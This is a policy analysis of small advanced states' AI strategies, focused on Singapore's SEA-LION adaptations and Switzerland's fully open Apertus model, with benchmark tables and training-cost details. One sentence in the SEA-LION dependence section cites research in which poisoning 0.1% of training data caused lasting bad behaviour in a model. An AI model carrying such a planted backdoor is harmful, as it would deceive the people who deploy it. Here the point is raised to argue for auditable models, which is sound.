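# Singapore, Switzerland and specialised AI strategies for small advanced states

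## What small advanced states can choose, and who argues for what

Singapore and Switzerland are rich countries of about six million and nine million people. Both have strong universities and capable public institutions, but neither can pay for an AI model to match the best that American and Chinese companies build. Both have looked for narrower roles. Singapore adapts other developers' models to the languages of Southeast Asia, tests AI systems and helps to write rules for them. Swiss public institutions train their own model and publish it in full, including the means to rebuild its training data. Analysts disagree about whether a small country gains much by specialising like this, or would do better to use its money and diplomacy to secure reliable access to foreign models.

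Singapore's public funding for AI research is far smaller than American companies' spending on AI infrastructure. Its government has committed over S$1 billion to public AI research and talent for 2025 to 2030, according to *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026), a factsheet from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information. That is about US$785 million at the exchange rate used in *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary by Pong Soon Wu for Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that American companies were on course to spend over US$300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. That estimate is more than 380 times Singapore's commitment for the whole period.

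The American sum buys infrastructure such as data centres and chips, while Singapore's goes to research and talent, but other comparisons show a similar gap. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts the expected capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in 2026 at more than $700 billion, much of it for AI. At that rate, the five companies spend US$785 million in about ten hours. Foreign companies outspend the government even inside Singapore, where the Government of Singapore expects Amazon's cloud business to invest S$23.5 billion by 2028.

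### Kinds of model and stages of training

Much of the argument is about what kind of model a country uses and which part of the training the country pays for. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. American companies mostly sell theirs as a service. The customer sends text to the company's computers and gets an answer back, and the company can change the price or close the account.

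An open-weight model is one that anybody can download. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it behaves. A government that holds a copy can run it on its own machines, and the developer cannot take it back. But the developer may keep the training data secret, so outsiders cannot check what went into the model. A fully open model comes with its weights, its training code, and either the data or the means to rebuild it. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), a report from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that relying on foreign open models is a much lighter dependence than relying on proprietary ones, though still a dependence.

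Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a unit of text, often part of a word) in a very large body of text. Pretraining takes most of the computing, which engineers usually measure in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A developer who does not want to pay for pretraining can use continued pretraining, which means training an existing model, called the base model, on new text, for instance in Thai or Indonesian. This avoids the largest expense, but the developer inherits the choices that the base model's developer made about data and design.

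### What Singapore and Switzerland chose

Singapore's government chose to be selective before the gap had grown so wide. *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0*, published in December 2023, set two goals. Under "Excellence", Singapore would "selectively develop peaks of excellence in AI", and under "Empowerment", it would help people, businesses and communities use AI with confidence. The strategy listed 15 actions for the next three to five years and grouped them under ten "enablers", the things the government thought an AI economy needs. Industry, government and research generate the activity. Talent, capabilities and "placemaking" (a physical site where people working in AI can meet) concern the workforce and the community. The other four are compute, data, a trusted environment, and a role for Singapore abroad as a "leader in thought and action".

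The plan set a target of 15,000 AI practitioners, which would triple the existing pool. Practitioners are the technical staff who build and deploy AI systems, not the top researchers, whom the government called "creators". For basic research, the government chose only three initial themes: reasoning, responsible AI, and AI that needs fewer resources.

In May 2026 the government kept the ten enablers, renamed one of them ("placemaking" became "ecosystem integration") and changed how much emphasis each receives. In February it had set up a National AI Council, chaired by Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. Under the council it is launching national "missions" in advanced manufacturing, financial services, connectivity (ports, airports and transport) and healthcare, which together made up around 40% of GDP in 2025. The Government of Singapore says the biggest shift since 2023 is the growing value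 of people who are not AI specialists. It wants 100,000 workers to become "AI bilingual", which means expert in their own field and able to apply AI to it, and it plans to help 10,000 enterprises move from testing AI to using it in their operations. In 2024, 14.5% of small and medium-sized firms used AI, up from 4.2% the year before, compared with 62.5% of larger firms.

A strategy based on adopting AI depends on access to good models. Singapore has SEA-LION, its own family of models for Southeast Asian languages, but government teams built a chatbot with OpenAI to guide citizens to public services. The terms on which foreign companies supply their models therefore matter a good deal to Singapore, however well its own specialities do.

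Switzerland's public institutions went further and pretrained their own fully open model, Apertus. Chatham House says the model is meant to be auditable and to support many languages without relying on foreign commercial providers.

### The case for specialising

Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, made this case at a conference on AI safety in May 2026. Singapore "will not, and cannot, try to outspend the world's biggest spenders on AI", she said in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026). It would compete on trust, where some other countries compete on market size, computing power or capital. She argued that businesses and public agencies will build AI into important systems only if they are confident that the systems are reliable, secure and properly governed, so a country that can give them this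 confidence should keep its AI sector growing for longer. She said a small country can contribute in areas including "trusted deployment, governance, cybersecurity, public-sector implementation, and real-world testing".

Teo acknowledged a weakness by naming over-dependence as one of her four worries, with countries relying on systems "that they do not control and cannot fully inspect". She also spoke of what a company *should* consider when deciding where to put a research centre, but gave no evidence that companies do choose on those grounds.

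Pong's RSIS commentary makes a harder-edged version of this argument for small states, including Singapore, Switzerland, Estonia, Ireland and the Nordic countries. He argues that a small state should embed itself in the AI supply chain, through data centres, cables, capital and talent, so deeply that larger powers would harm their own interests by coercing it. "The deeper the entrenchment, the greater their bargaining power", he writes. Singapore has over 70 data centres and more than 25 undersea cables, and hosts both American and Chinese technology firms. Switzerland links drug companies such as Roche and Novartis with its two federal technical universities. Estonia hosts NATO's cyber defence centre. Pong offers these as signs of influence, but none of them is a case in which entrenchment stopped a larger power from doing something. Ireland is a mixed example, since Pong praises it as the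 "Silicon Valley" of Europe but also cites its failure to block European Union rulings on its tax arrangements with Apple.

The word "specialise" also covers two different ambitions. Chatham House's model is ASML, the Dutch company that alone makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, so the whole industry has to deal with it. Teo wants Singapore to be a place that companies and governments prefer to deal with, which is worth having but gives much less leverage, because they could go elsewhere. The trade publication GovInsider, in *In a two-horse AI race, not hitching a ride is the way forward*, recommends that other small countries follow Singapore's approach, which it describes as a set of "easily replicable steps". Copying Singapore seems harder than that, because a region does not need many trusted hubs.

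### The case for securing access first

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI and middle powers, argues in *Import Imperatives* that countries will need AI close to the best available, for three reasons. Firms with weaker models may lose to rivals with stronger ones. A government without good AI may be overwhelmed by the filings, legal challenges and synthetic media that others produce with it. Attackers will have near-leading models, so defenders will need them too. He concludes that countries other than the United States and China should import such models, because only those two have the capital, energy, chips and revenue to build them.

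He worries most about the half-measure of a national champion that builds decent models some way behind the frontier. He writes that such a project "fails extraordinarily slowly". It ties up money and political pride, and tempts the government to push inferior products on its own economy. He would allow limited support for it, as long as it does not compete with imports.

Leicht argues that ordinary subscriptions are inadequate for something this important, because the supplier sets the terms and can change them. He wants government-backed agreements with the developers that guard against rising prices, shortages and a complete cut-off. To cope with higher prices, a country should keep its systems able to switch between suppliers. Shortages are harder to handle. A developer with too few chips may serve other customers first, so a country should buy from providers in several places and perhaps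 run some computing at home. Nothing fully protects against a complete cut-off, but secure domestic facilities for the most sensitive uses would reduce the harm, as would a second-rank developer in a friendly country to fall back on.

Leicht still sees value in niches. In an earlier essay, *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, he suggested that a sustainable AI-related sector might be enough to persuade developers and their governments to supply a country. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies, which closely resembles Singapore's missions. Leicht and Teo differ over what comes first. Leicht values a niche mainly because it helps a country pay and bargain for access.

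By June 2026, after Washington had briefly cut off foreign users from two leading American models, he had become gloomier. In *The Moonshot* he wrote that a country wanting real independence has to compete at the frontier by methods known to work, and that "anything else is sovereignty theatre". This would take a coalition project costing $500 billion, more than 600 times Singapore's research commitment. Guy Ward Jackson, in *The Future's Not Set*, called the essay the best thing written on the subject but replied that it also risked "being a case for doing nothing". That complaint is fair, at least for a small country that could not raise that much money.

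*Against Comparative Advantage*, a 2026 essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, argues that a middle power should fund a state-backed laboratory whose models would serve as an "always-on fallback". The laboratory would also strengthen the country's bargaining position. The essay holds that access to American frontier models "should remain the priority", but that this access is unreliable. Companies already release some models only to approved users, for safety and to stop rivals copying them, and the essay argues that each restriction gives Washington a more precise way to reward or punish allies. Nor does it consider open-weight models a reliable substitute, because developers may stop releasing them (Alibaba kept the latest two in its Qwen series closed) and countries will not want Chinese models in defence.

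The essay takes its title from South Korean steel. In 1969 the World Bank advised that the country had no comparative advantage in making it, but by 1981 the Bank was calling the Korean company POSCO the world's most efficient producer. The example shows that the experts were wrong, but POSCO overtook the leader, whereas the proposed laboratories would stay behind the American frontier by design. The case for them depends on how much a second-best model is worth, which the steel example does not show.

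### Aligning with one superpower, or hedging between them

A country that puts access first has to decide how closely to tie itself to the supplier. Chatham House presents full alignment with the United States or China as one of four pathways, alongside specialising, sharing and hedging. Varela Sandoval and colleagues write that for many middle powers, deliberate alignment is "the most strategically coherent pathway to sovereign AI". The country commits to one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access, preferential treatment, security and lower costs. It need not spread limited resources across many partnerships or build capabilities it cannot afford.

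Their example of alignment is the United Arab Emirates, which joined the American Stargate data-centre programme as its first foreign partner. It gave up hopes of full technological independence in return for access to advanced models and a great deal of infrastructure. But it also contributed capital and energy, including, by Chatham House's account, a commitment to invest $200 billion in AI infrastructure. A junior partner has little room to adjust if the superpower's priorities change, and it loses the technology and markets of the other bloc. Alignment therefore depends on one superpower staying "both willing and able" to provide access over the long term. Leicht also leans towards alignment, arguing that America should be the world's partner of choice, though he accepts that some countries will do well by playing both sides.

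Singapore is one of the states that work with both the United States and China. Varela Sandoval and colleagues class it with Japan as hedging, which means buying from several foreign suppliers and building national capacity only where independence is essential. Open-weight models make hedging easier because a country can adapt several and drop any that perform poorly. Hedging still requires skilled staff and may make both Washington and Beijing suspicious.

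### Pooling resources with other middle powers

The case for joint action starts from the same figures as the case for specialising. The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and mid-sized economies cannot overcome such concentration through national efforts alone. Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Airbus for AI*, count Switzerland among these economies. Their title refers to the European governments that pooled money and engineers in the 1970s to compete with Boeing. Taylor and Tan, in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, start from Apertus. They want middle powers to spread such public models more widely and then pool energy, computing, data and talent to close the gap with the frontier.

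Brookings proposes a more cautious design called "modular sovereignty". Countries would share what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing and testing, and keep national control over applications and language. Members would receive access in proportion to what they contribute. The aim is "to ensure that dependence does not lead to subordination". The best opening is in industrial AI and robotics for hospitals, power grids and ports, where buyers care who controls the system and will pay more for a trusted supplier. Brookings acknowledges that the design would require several hundred billion dollars and that existing European and national instruments could supply only tens of billions. It puts more hope in procurement, because EU public authorities buy roughly €2 trillion of goods and services a year and firm orders from them would give companies revenue to borrow against.

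In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026), Siyi Liu of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy calls complete self-reliance an illusion and recommends smaller, close-knit coalitions in which each member brings a different speciality. Her example is the supply chain for photonic chips, where French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies each provide a part. Her proposal combines specialising with pooling, since a country needs a speciality to be worth inviting.

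### How much of this applies to a country of six or nine million

Teo and Pong write about small states. Nearly everyone else writes for "middle powers", a term that usually means any advanced economy other than the United States and China, though its scope varies by author. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) includes all OECD and middle-income countries except those two. Read literally, that definition excludes Singapore, a rich country outside the OECD. Brookings focuses on Europe, Japan and South Korea, and lists Canada, India, the United Kingdom, Australia and the Nordic countries as possible later members. *Against Comparative Advantage* addresses Germany and Japan.

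Leicht's reasons for wanting frontier AI apply almost unchanged to a small state, and are perhaps stronger there, because firms in Singapore or Zurich sell mostly abroad and face foreign competitors immediately. His remedy, a national agreement with an AI developer, applies less well, because it depends on what the buyer can offer or withhold, and six million people are a small market. But they also need fewer chips, so a supplier short of capacity would gain little by rationing them. Alignment on Emirati terms would be even harder, because Singapore doesn't have $200 billion to offer and would lose more than most countries by shutting out one side's companies.

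The argument for a national fallback model weakens most when applied to small states. A training run costs the same whether six million people use the result or 120 million, so the cost per person is higher in a smaller country. Pooling would spread the cost, but if access is proportional to contribution, a small member gets a small share. Singapore's entire research commitment would cover about 0.16% of a $500 billion project. Liu's coalitions suit small states better because they reward members for having something the others lack. It is unclear whether Singapore's or Switzerland's speciality is scarce enough to count.

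Hardly anyone in this debate thinks a small state could reach the frontier alone, or objects to it specialising in a niche. People disagree about the value of particular niches. One dispute is whether a model adapted to regional languages gives users anything they would not get from its base model or from a frontier model. Another is whether a fully open national model justifies the cost of pretraining when stronger open-weight models are free to download. A third is whether testing AI systems and helping to write the rules gives a small state any influence over the companies and governments that control the best models, or more reliable access to those models.

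## SEA-LION: does adapting other developers' models serve the region?

Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues point out in *SEA-HELM* (2025) that nearly 700 million people in Southeast Asia speak more than 1,000 languages, most of which the major AI models of 2023 did not support. In late 2023 AI Singapore, a national network of research institutions, launched SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) under a S$70 million government programme. AI Singapore wanted open models that would handle the region's languages and customs better than models trained mostly on English. Alibaba released its SeaLLM models, for much the same languages, within days of SEA-LION, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Speaking in Code* (2025).

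### From its own models to adapted ones

AI Singapore trained its first, small SEA-LION models from scratch, then switched to adapting Meta's Llama 3. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes how it adapted two models for version 3: Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters (weights), and Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion. AI Singapore continued pretraining each model on 200 billion tokens, 55% in Southeast Asian languages, 25% in English and 20% in computer code. The English helped to prevent "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones. The training took about six days on 64 GPUs for Llama and ten for Gemma, or roughly 9,200 and 15,400 GPU-hours.

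Adaptation raised Llama's score from 41.48 to 61.84 and Gemma's from 55.33 to 69.35 on SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's own set of tests. Before adaptation, Gemma scored about 14 points higher than Llama, so the choice of base model mattered nearly as much as the adaptation. The team chose Gemma partly for its vocabulary, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*.

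AI Singapore later released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen, and headlines said, about half correctly, that Singapore had switched from Meta to Alibaba. It did drop Meta's Llama, but it kept Google, a supplier since version 3. *OPENSEAL* (Nguyen, Qorib and Ng, 2026) lists the bases of version 4 as Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. The Gemma model received about 500 billion tokens of continued pretraining, five times as many as the Qwen model. AI Singapore has usually used several base models at once. It has also adapted Apertus, the Swiss model, and in September 2026 it reported on version 4.8, which starts from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.

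### How AI Singapore made version 4.8

AI Singapore (2026) describes two sizes of version 4.8, with 30 billion and 120 billion parameters. Each model uses only a tenth of its parameters for any given token, so it needs less computation than a model of the same size that uses all of them.

The first stage was continued pretraining. AI Singapore relied on questions with answers, worked reasoning, code, and sentences paired with their English translations, and used little ordinary web text. The 30B model trained on 150 billion tokens and the 120B model on 33.5 billion. The report's introduction implies 150 billion for both, but its training table gives the lower figure for the 120B model. Training the 120B model took 186.65 hours on 32 NVIDIA H200 chips, or about 5,970 GPU-hours. The 30B model took about 3,660 GPU-hours.

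The second stage was post-training, mainly by a method called on-policy distillation. In ordinary distillation a large "teacher" model writes answers and a smaller "student" learns to copy them. Here the student writes its own answer first. The teacher, NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra, then scores that answer token by token, giving the probabilities it would have assigned to each possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing a quantity called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

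Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) is the student's probability for token v and q(v) is the teacher's. The sum is zero when the two agree, and it grows when the student gives a high probability to tokens that the teacher gives a low one. Training therefore corrects mistakes in the student's own answers, and the corrections change as those answers do. AI Singapore mixed in conventional examples of instructions with good answers, in the main regional languages and English. Finally, it merged each model's weights with those of one of NVIDIA's own finished models. Ng and colleagues had used merging in version 3 to recover skills lost in training.

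For the 120B model, post-training began with 112 chips and took 24 hours, adding about 2,700 GPU-hours for a total of roughly 8,700. Nguyen and colleagues put the cost of 1,440 GPU-hours on the same kind of chip at just under US$12,000. At that rate, the final run of the 120B model cost about US$72,000 in computing, which is low because NVIDIA had already paid for the pretraining. The figure excludes failed experiments, data work, testing and the salaries of the 41 people the report lists as contributors, but even several times that sum is small for a government.

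### How SEA-HELM scores a model

Susanto and colleagues organised SEA-HELM around five "pillars": standard language tasks such as translation and summarising, chat and instruction-following, grammar, culture, and safety. Native speakers took part at each stage, and the prompts are in the language under test. When the team translated an English test, they removed items that made no sense locally, such as instructions to change capital letters in Thai or Tamil, which have none. The culture pillar began with 150 prompts about situations that Filipinos might face in daily life.

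The scoring first converts each raw result to a scale on which random guessing earns 0 and a perfect result earns 100. On a test with four options per question, 25% correct becomes 0 and 70% correct becomes 60. It then averages the scores within each skill, across the skills for each language, and across the languages, which all count equally. The current version covers seven languages, and AI Singapore runs each model eight times to reduce the effect of chance.

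AI Singapore runs this benchmark and also builds models that it wants to score well on it. The tests are public, and nothing suggests that AI Singapore has rigged them. But a team that chooses what to measure will probably also train its models for it, so results from independent tests deserve more weight.

### What version 4.8 gained

The table gives SEA-HELM scores for the two SEA-LION models and the NVIDIA models from which they descend.

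| Language | Nemotron 3 Nano (30B) | SEA-LION v4.8 (30B) | Nemotron 3 Super (120B) | SEA-LION v4.8 (120B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 3.23 | 10.61 | 4.98 | 31.35 |
| Tamil | 22.50 | 33.14 | 21.83 | 56.35 |
| Vietnamese | 60.72 | 64.86 | 55.31 | 70.36 |
| Thai | 62.90 | 62.60 | 56.61 | 68.66 |
| Malay | 58.00 | 62.09 | 68.66 | 73.25 |
| Filipino | 55.53 | 61.82 | 66.92 | 71.01 |
| Indonesian | 65.36 | 65.87 | 70.78 | 73.10 |
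| Average | 46.89 | 51.57 | 49.30 | 63.44 |

The 120B model's average rose by 14 points, and Burmese and Tamil account for over 60% of that rise. Indonesian, which has far more speakers than either, gained about two points. The adaptation mostly helped with languages that NVIDIA's model handled very badly. In Burmese, NVIDIA's model scored zero on culture, knowledge, reasoning and safety, which means it did no better than guessing. Part of the improvement may come from better formatting, because the original SEA-HELM counts an answer without the requested label as blank, and the model's score for following instructions in Burmese rose from 17.99 to 61.65.

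The 30B model gained less, and its Thai score fell slightly. (The report's abstract gives the 30B model's starting score as 46.06, but that is the score of a different NVIDIA model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.) Adaptation also made the 120B model worse at generating Filipino text, lowering its score from 54.69 to 49.95, and reduced its Indonesian safety score from 55.19 to 49.32.

More training data cannot fully solve the problems caused by the tokenizer, the fixed dictionary that a model uses to split text into tokens. AI Singapore kept NVIDIA's tokenizer, which needs about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as the earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did. Each token requires computation, so a Tamil answer takes several times as much computation to produce. The 128,000 tokens the model can take in at once hold only as much Tamil as about 26,000 would have held with the earlier tokenizer,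 and the training tokens also cover less text. Replacing the tokenizer would have meant changing the parts of the model that read and write tokens, and AI Singapore left that for later.

Commercial models have the same problem to different degrees. *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5's tokenizer needs nearly seven times as many tokens for Lao as for English, while Gemini 3 Pro's needs 2.3 times as many. Gemma's tokenizer was also fairly efficient across the region's scripts. The team therefore gave up one of the advantages for which it had chosen Gemma when it moved to Nemotron.

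### Against models that SEA-LION did not start from

AI Singapore's results for SEA-LION version 4.8 compare it only with NVIDIA's models. They show that the training worked. But a hospital in Yangon or a bank in Jakarta can choose any model on the market, and if the base model was weak, SEA-LION could still perform worse than an unadapted rival despite a large improvement.

Han and colleagues at Google Research ran the best outside test so far, although it covers version 4, not 4.8. They had existing tests professionally translated into 12 Southeast Asian languages. The table gives average scores for the eight languages with the least training text available, including Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Malay. For translation, a lower score is better.

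| Model | Mathematics | Science | Reading questions | Translation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.2 | 53.2 | 57.1 | 11.6 |
| SEA-LION v3 9B (from Gemma 2 9B) | 70.0 | 57.1 | 65.2 | 9.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 57.1 | 69.2 | 9.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 | 71.5 | 73.9 | 6.1 |
| SEA-LION v4 27B (from Gemma 3 27B) | 83.8 | 71.5 | 74.4 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 96.4 | 86.1 | 81.7 | 3.5 |

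Adaptation clearly helped in version 3, where it made a 9-billion-parameter model perform nearly as well as an unadapted one three times its size. In version 4 the advantage almost disappeared because Google had improved Gemma so much. Han and colleagues still call regional training "a vital strategy", but their version 4 scores hardly support that. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a commercial model, scored well above both the adapted and unadapted Gemma models.

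Google makes Gemma and Gemini, so this test is not neutral either. It uses translated school mathematics, which measures little local knowledge, and it leaves out Tamil, where version 4.8 gained most.

SEA-LION does better on culture. *SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026), a paper partly by researchers at AI Singapore, tests whether models can draw inferences that depend on local facts. For example, if Dan buys a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall, a model should infer that he has bought a durian. On the harder questions, asked in regional languages, the 32B SEA-LION built on Qwen scored 81.85, compared with 79.48 for its unadapted base, 81.75 for Gemini 3 Flash and 78.68 for GPT-5.4. An open model of modest size matched or beat the commercial models in the test, though newer commercial models have since come out. Its lead over Gemini amounts to less than one of the 717 hard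 questions.

The same study also gives two reasons for doubt. The SEA-LION model built on Gemma 3 scored less than a point higher than Gemma 3 itself, and Google's newer Gemma 4 scored slightly higher than both without any adaptation. When Chomphooyod and colleagues gave the unadapted Gemma 3 a short summary of the cultural topic along with the question, its score rose to 77.59, compared with 77.53 for the adapted model without the summary. For some uses, then, a developer could get the same benefit by looking up background material and adding it to the prompt, provided they can tell which topic a question is about.

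Arabic offers a comparison from outside the region. In *HELM Arabic*, a leaderboard from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, Mai, Taleb and Elhagry (2025) found that open-weight models trained or tuned for Arabic trailed general ones, the best of which was Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. They caution that age may explain this, since the newest Arabic-tuned family in that group was over a year old, dating from October 2024. They later corrected a bug that had slightly changed some scores. The overall winner was LLM-X from Arabic.AI, which helped to produce the leaderboard. Even if age explains the gap, falling out of date is the main weakness of adapted models. General models keep improving, so somebody has to keep paying to redo the adaptation.

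Adaptation seems to help most where the base model is weak, and base models are getting stronger. Burmese may be an exception for some time. *BURMESE-SAN* (Aung, Montalan and colleagues, 2026) found that regional fine-tuning substantially improved performance in Burmese, as did newer generations of models. Version 4.8 made large gains in Burmese and Tamil, but its base model was unusually poor in both. Those gains do not show whether SEA-LION is now better in those languages than an unadapted Gemma 4.

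### The other reasons for building it

Supporters of SEA-LION can reply that it has benefits beyond a few points on a benchmark. The project is cheap, and a ministry or bank can use the model without sending data abroad. The second point is a good argument against relying on commercial models such as Gemini, but plain Gemma or Qwen can also be used without sending data abroad.

The by-products make a stronger case. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges* reports the release of over a trillion tokens of Southeast Asian text, as well as benchmarks for the region. Other developers can use these regardless of which model is ahead, and Nguyen and colleagues have already used the text in their experiments. Small, specialised tools may also be worth making. *SEA-LION-Embedding* (2026) presents a 600-million-parameter model that turns text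 into numbers so that a computer can search it by meaning. On tests in ten regional languages, it beat a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, but only narrowly beat the best comparable general model, by 0.800 to 0.789.

Supporters also point to over 60 deployments and to GoTo, the Indonesian ride-hailing and payments company, which built its Sahabat-AI models for Indonesian languages on SEA-LION. The deployments show that organisations find SEA-LION usable, but not that it serves them better than another model would. Sahabat-AI is better evidence, since GoTo could have started directly from Llama or Gemma. But GoTo chose an earlier version, when SEA-LION's lead over its base models was large.

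### Dependence on the base models

SEA-LION reduces Singapore's reliance on any one company, but not its reliance on foreign companies as a group. AI Singapore has moved between Meta, Google, Alibaba and NVIDIA, and each new adaptation took thousands of GPU-hours, not millions. But SEA-LION needs somebody to keep releasing good new weights, and Alibaba has already closed its latest models. Version 4.8 also depends on NVIDIA for much more than a base model. NVIDIA provided the starting weights, the teacher model, the models used in the final merge, the training software and the chips.

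Nguyen and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore, also object that none of the existing Southeast Asian models is fully open, so a government cannot rule out that someone has planted harmful material in the training data. They cite research in which poisoning 0.1% of the data was enough to cause lasting bad behaviour. Their alternative, OpenSeal, starts from OLMo 2, a fully open model trained almost entirely on English. They trained it for a further 180 hours on eight chips, using translated sentence pairs, plus some of its original English data to prevent forgetting.

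OpenSeal translated better than an 8-billion-parameter SEA-LION v3.5, scoring 31.12 against 25.37 from English and 38.04 against 32.03 into English, and roughly matched it on reasoning. The sentence pairs made the difference, since an otherwise similar model trained on ordinary text in each language scored only 24.17 from English. OpenSeal is small and has had no post-training, so it cannot yet serve as an assistant. But it shows that if a stronger fully open base existed, a Singaporean team could start from a model it can inspect, at very low cost.

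A fair test of SEA-LION would compare version 4.8 with the NVIDIA model it was adapted from, the best unadapted open-weight models that cost about the same to run, and the current commercial leaders. People outside AI Singapore and Google should run the test, using questions written by native speakers of Tamil, Burmese, Khmer and Lao as well as the larger languages. Every model should get the same background material in its prompts, and the results should include the cost of each answer, so that inefficient tokenizers count against the models that use them. AI Singapore would have good reason to keep adapting new models if SEA-LION beat the unadapted open ones in the smaller languages; otherwise, the money would be better spent on data and benchmarks.

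## Apertus: is a fully open national model worth its cost?

AI Singapore now leaves the pretraining of its main models to other developers. The Swiss AI Initiative, a collaboration between two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), pretrained its own models. It released them in September 2025 as Apertus (Latin for "open"), with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They were trained on Alps, a public supercomputer with 10,752 NVIDIA chips that CSCS runs in Lugano.

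Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, wants Apertus to give organisations a trustworthy model to build on, and says it is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies" (ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS, 2026). A canton or hospital can check what the model learned from, run it on its own machines and change it. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) adds that the work develops the expertise needed to teach the next generation of engineers. These aims don't require the best model in the world, but Apertus has to offer something that other free models lack, including a few that are also fully open.

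### What went into the model

*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team pretrained both sizes on 15 trillion tokens, about 40% of them in languages other than English. The text came from 1,811 languages, but post-training covered only 149 and the tests 94. Without post-training in a language, a model may be able to continue a sentence in it but struggle to answer questions. The figure of 1,800 languages often used to describe Apertus is therefore a poor measure of how many people can use it in their own language.

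The team also published a charter of the eleven principles it trained the model to follow, such as accuracy, preventing harm and keeping humans in control. It surveyed 163 Swiss residents, who overwhelmingly agreed with all eleven, though few people would object to principles like these. During training, the team used Qwen3-32B, one of Alibaba's open-weight models, to score possible answers against the charter. Version 1.5 also used a Qwen model as a judge. An auditor can read the charter and the judge's instructions, but can't find out what data the judge was trained on.

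### Applying opt-outs to old web pages

Website owners use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers (programs that copy web pages) which pages not to copy. Developers who respect these files usually check them only at the time of crawling, so blocking AI crawlers today does not affect copies made in earlier years.

The Apertus team applied website owners' current crawling preferences to old copies of their sites. It downloaded the January 2025 robots.txt files of the million English-language domains and the million domains in other languages that contributed the most text. Where a file blocked AI crawlers, the team removed the blocked content from every crawl between 2013 and 2024. If a newspaper had allowed crawling in 2016 but blocked it in 2024, the team removed its 2016 articles too. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that this removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the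 tokens in other languages.

The method still misses a good deal. The team kept a site's text when it found no robots.txt file, and the filter can't catch copies of an article on other people's sites. Version 1.5 also started from the weights of version 1.0, so an owner who opted out between the two can keep a page out of the new training data, but the model has already learned from it. Images are harder still, because many collections don't record the web page where a picture appeared. In its model card, *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, Swiss AI therefore promises to respect opt-outs only "where possible".

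### Keeping the model from reciting its training text

Language models can learn passages by heart, which creates legal trouble if the passages are private or under copyright. The Apertus team tried to prevent this with a method called the Goldfish objective. Ordinary pretraining raises the probability that the model gives to each correct next token, but the Goldfish objective leaves about one token in 50 out of the calculation:

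L(θ) = −(1/|G|) Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, and P is the probability that the model, with weights θ, assigns to it given the tokens before it. Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts toward L and 0 if it does not, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. Training minimises L.

Suppose a novel contains the sentence "She put the letter in the blue drawer", and the training objective leaves out "blue". The word is still in the model's input, so the model learns that "drawer" follows it, but it isn't trained to predict "blue" at that point. If asked later to recite the passage, it has to guess the word, and may write "top" instead and then diverge from the original. A passage of 500 tokens has about ten such gaps.

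The gaps must fall in the same places each time a passage recurs, or the model could learn the missing word from another copy. The software therefore chooses them with a hash, a calculation that turns the preceding 50 tokens into a number, always the same one for the same tokens.

To test the method, the team planted passages from old books in the training data, repeating some up to 128 times. It then gave the model the beginning of each passage and compared the next 500 tokens the model produced with the original. The team scored the match with Rouge-L, the share of the original's tokens that the model reproduced in the right order. The 70B model had memorised almost nothing from these passages. When it always chose the most likely next token, it scored 0.178 on passages it had never seen and 0.188 on those it had seen 128 times.

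But 22 of the 10,672 passages scored 0.7 or more. All came from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems and the Bible, which appear many times elsewhere on the web. Those copies have different line breaks, and a single extra line break changes the hash and moves the gaps, so the model is eventually trained on every word. Websites copy copyrighted song lyrics and news agency stories in much the same way, so the method probably protects those less well too.

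### What the training cost

A common rule for estimating training effort allows six arithmetic operations per parameter per token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. For the larger model this gives

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate 6.74 × 10²⁴, about 7% more. The rule leaves out some of the work, such as comparing the tokens in a passage with one another.

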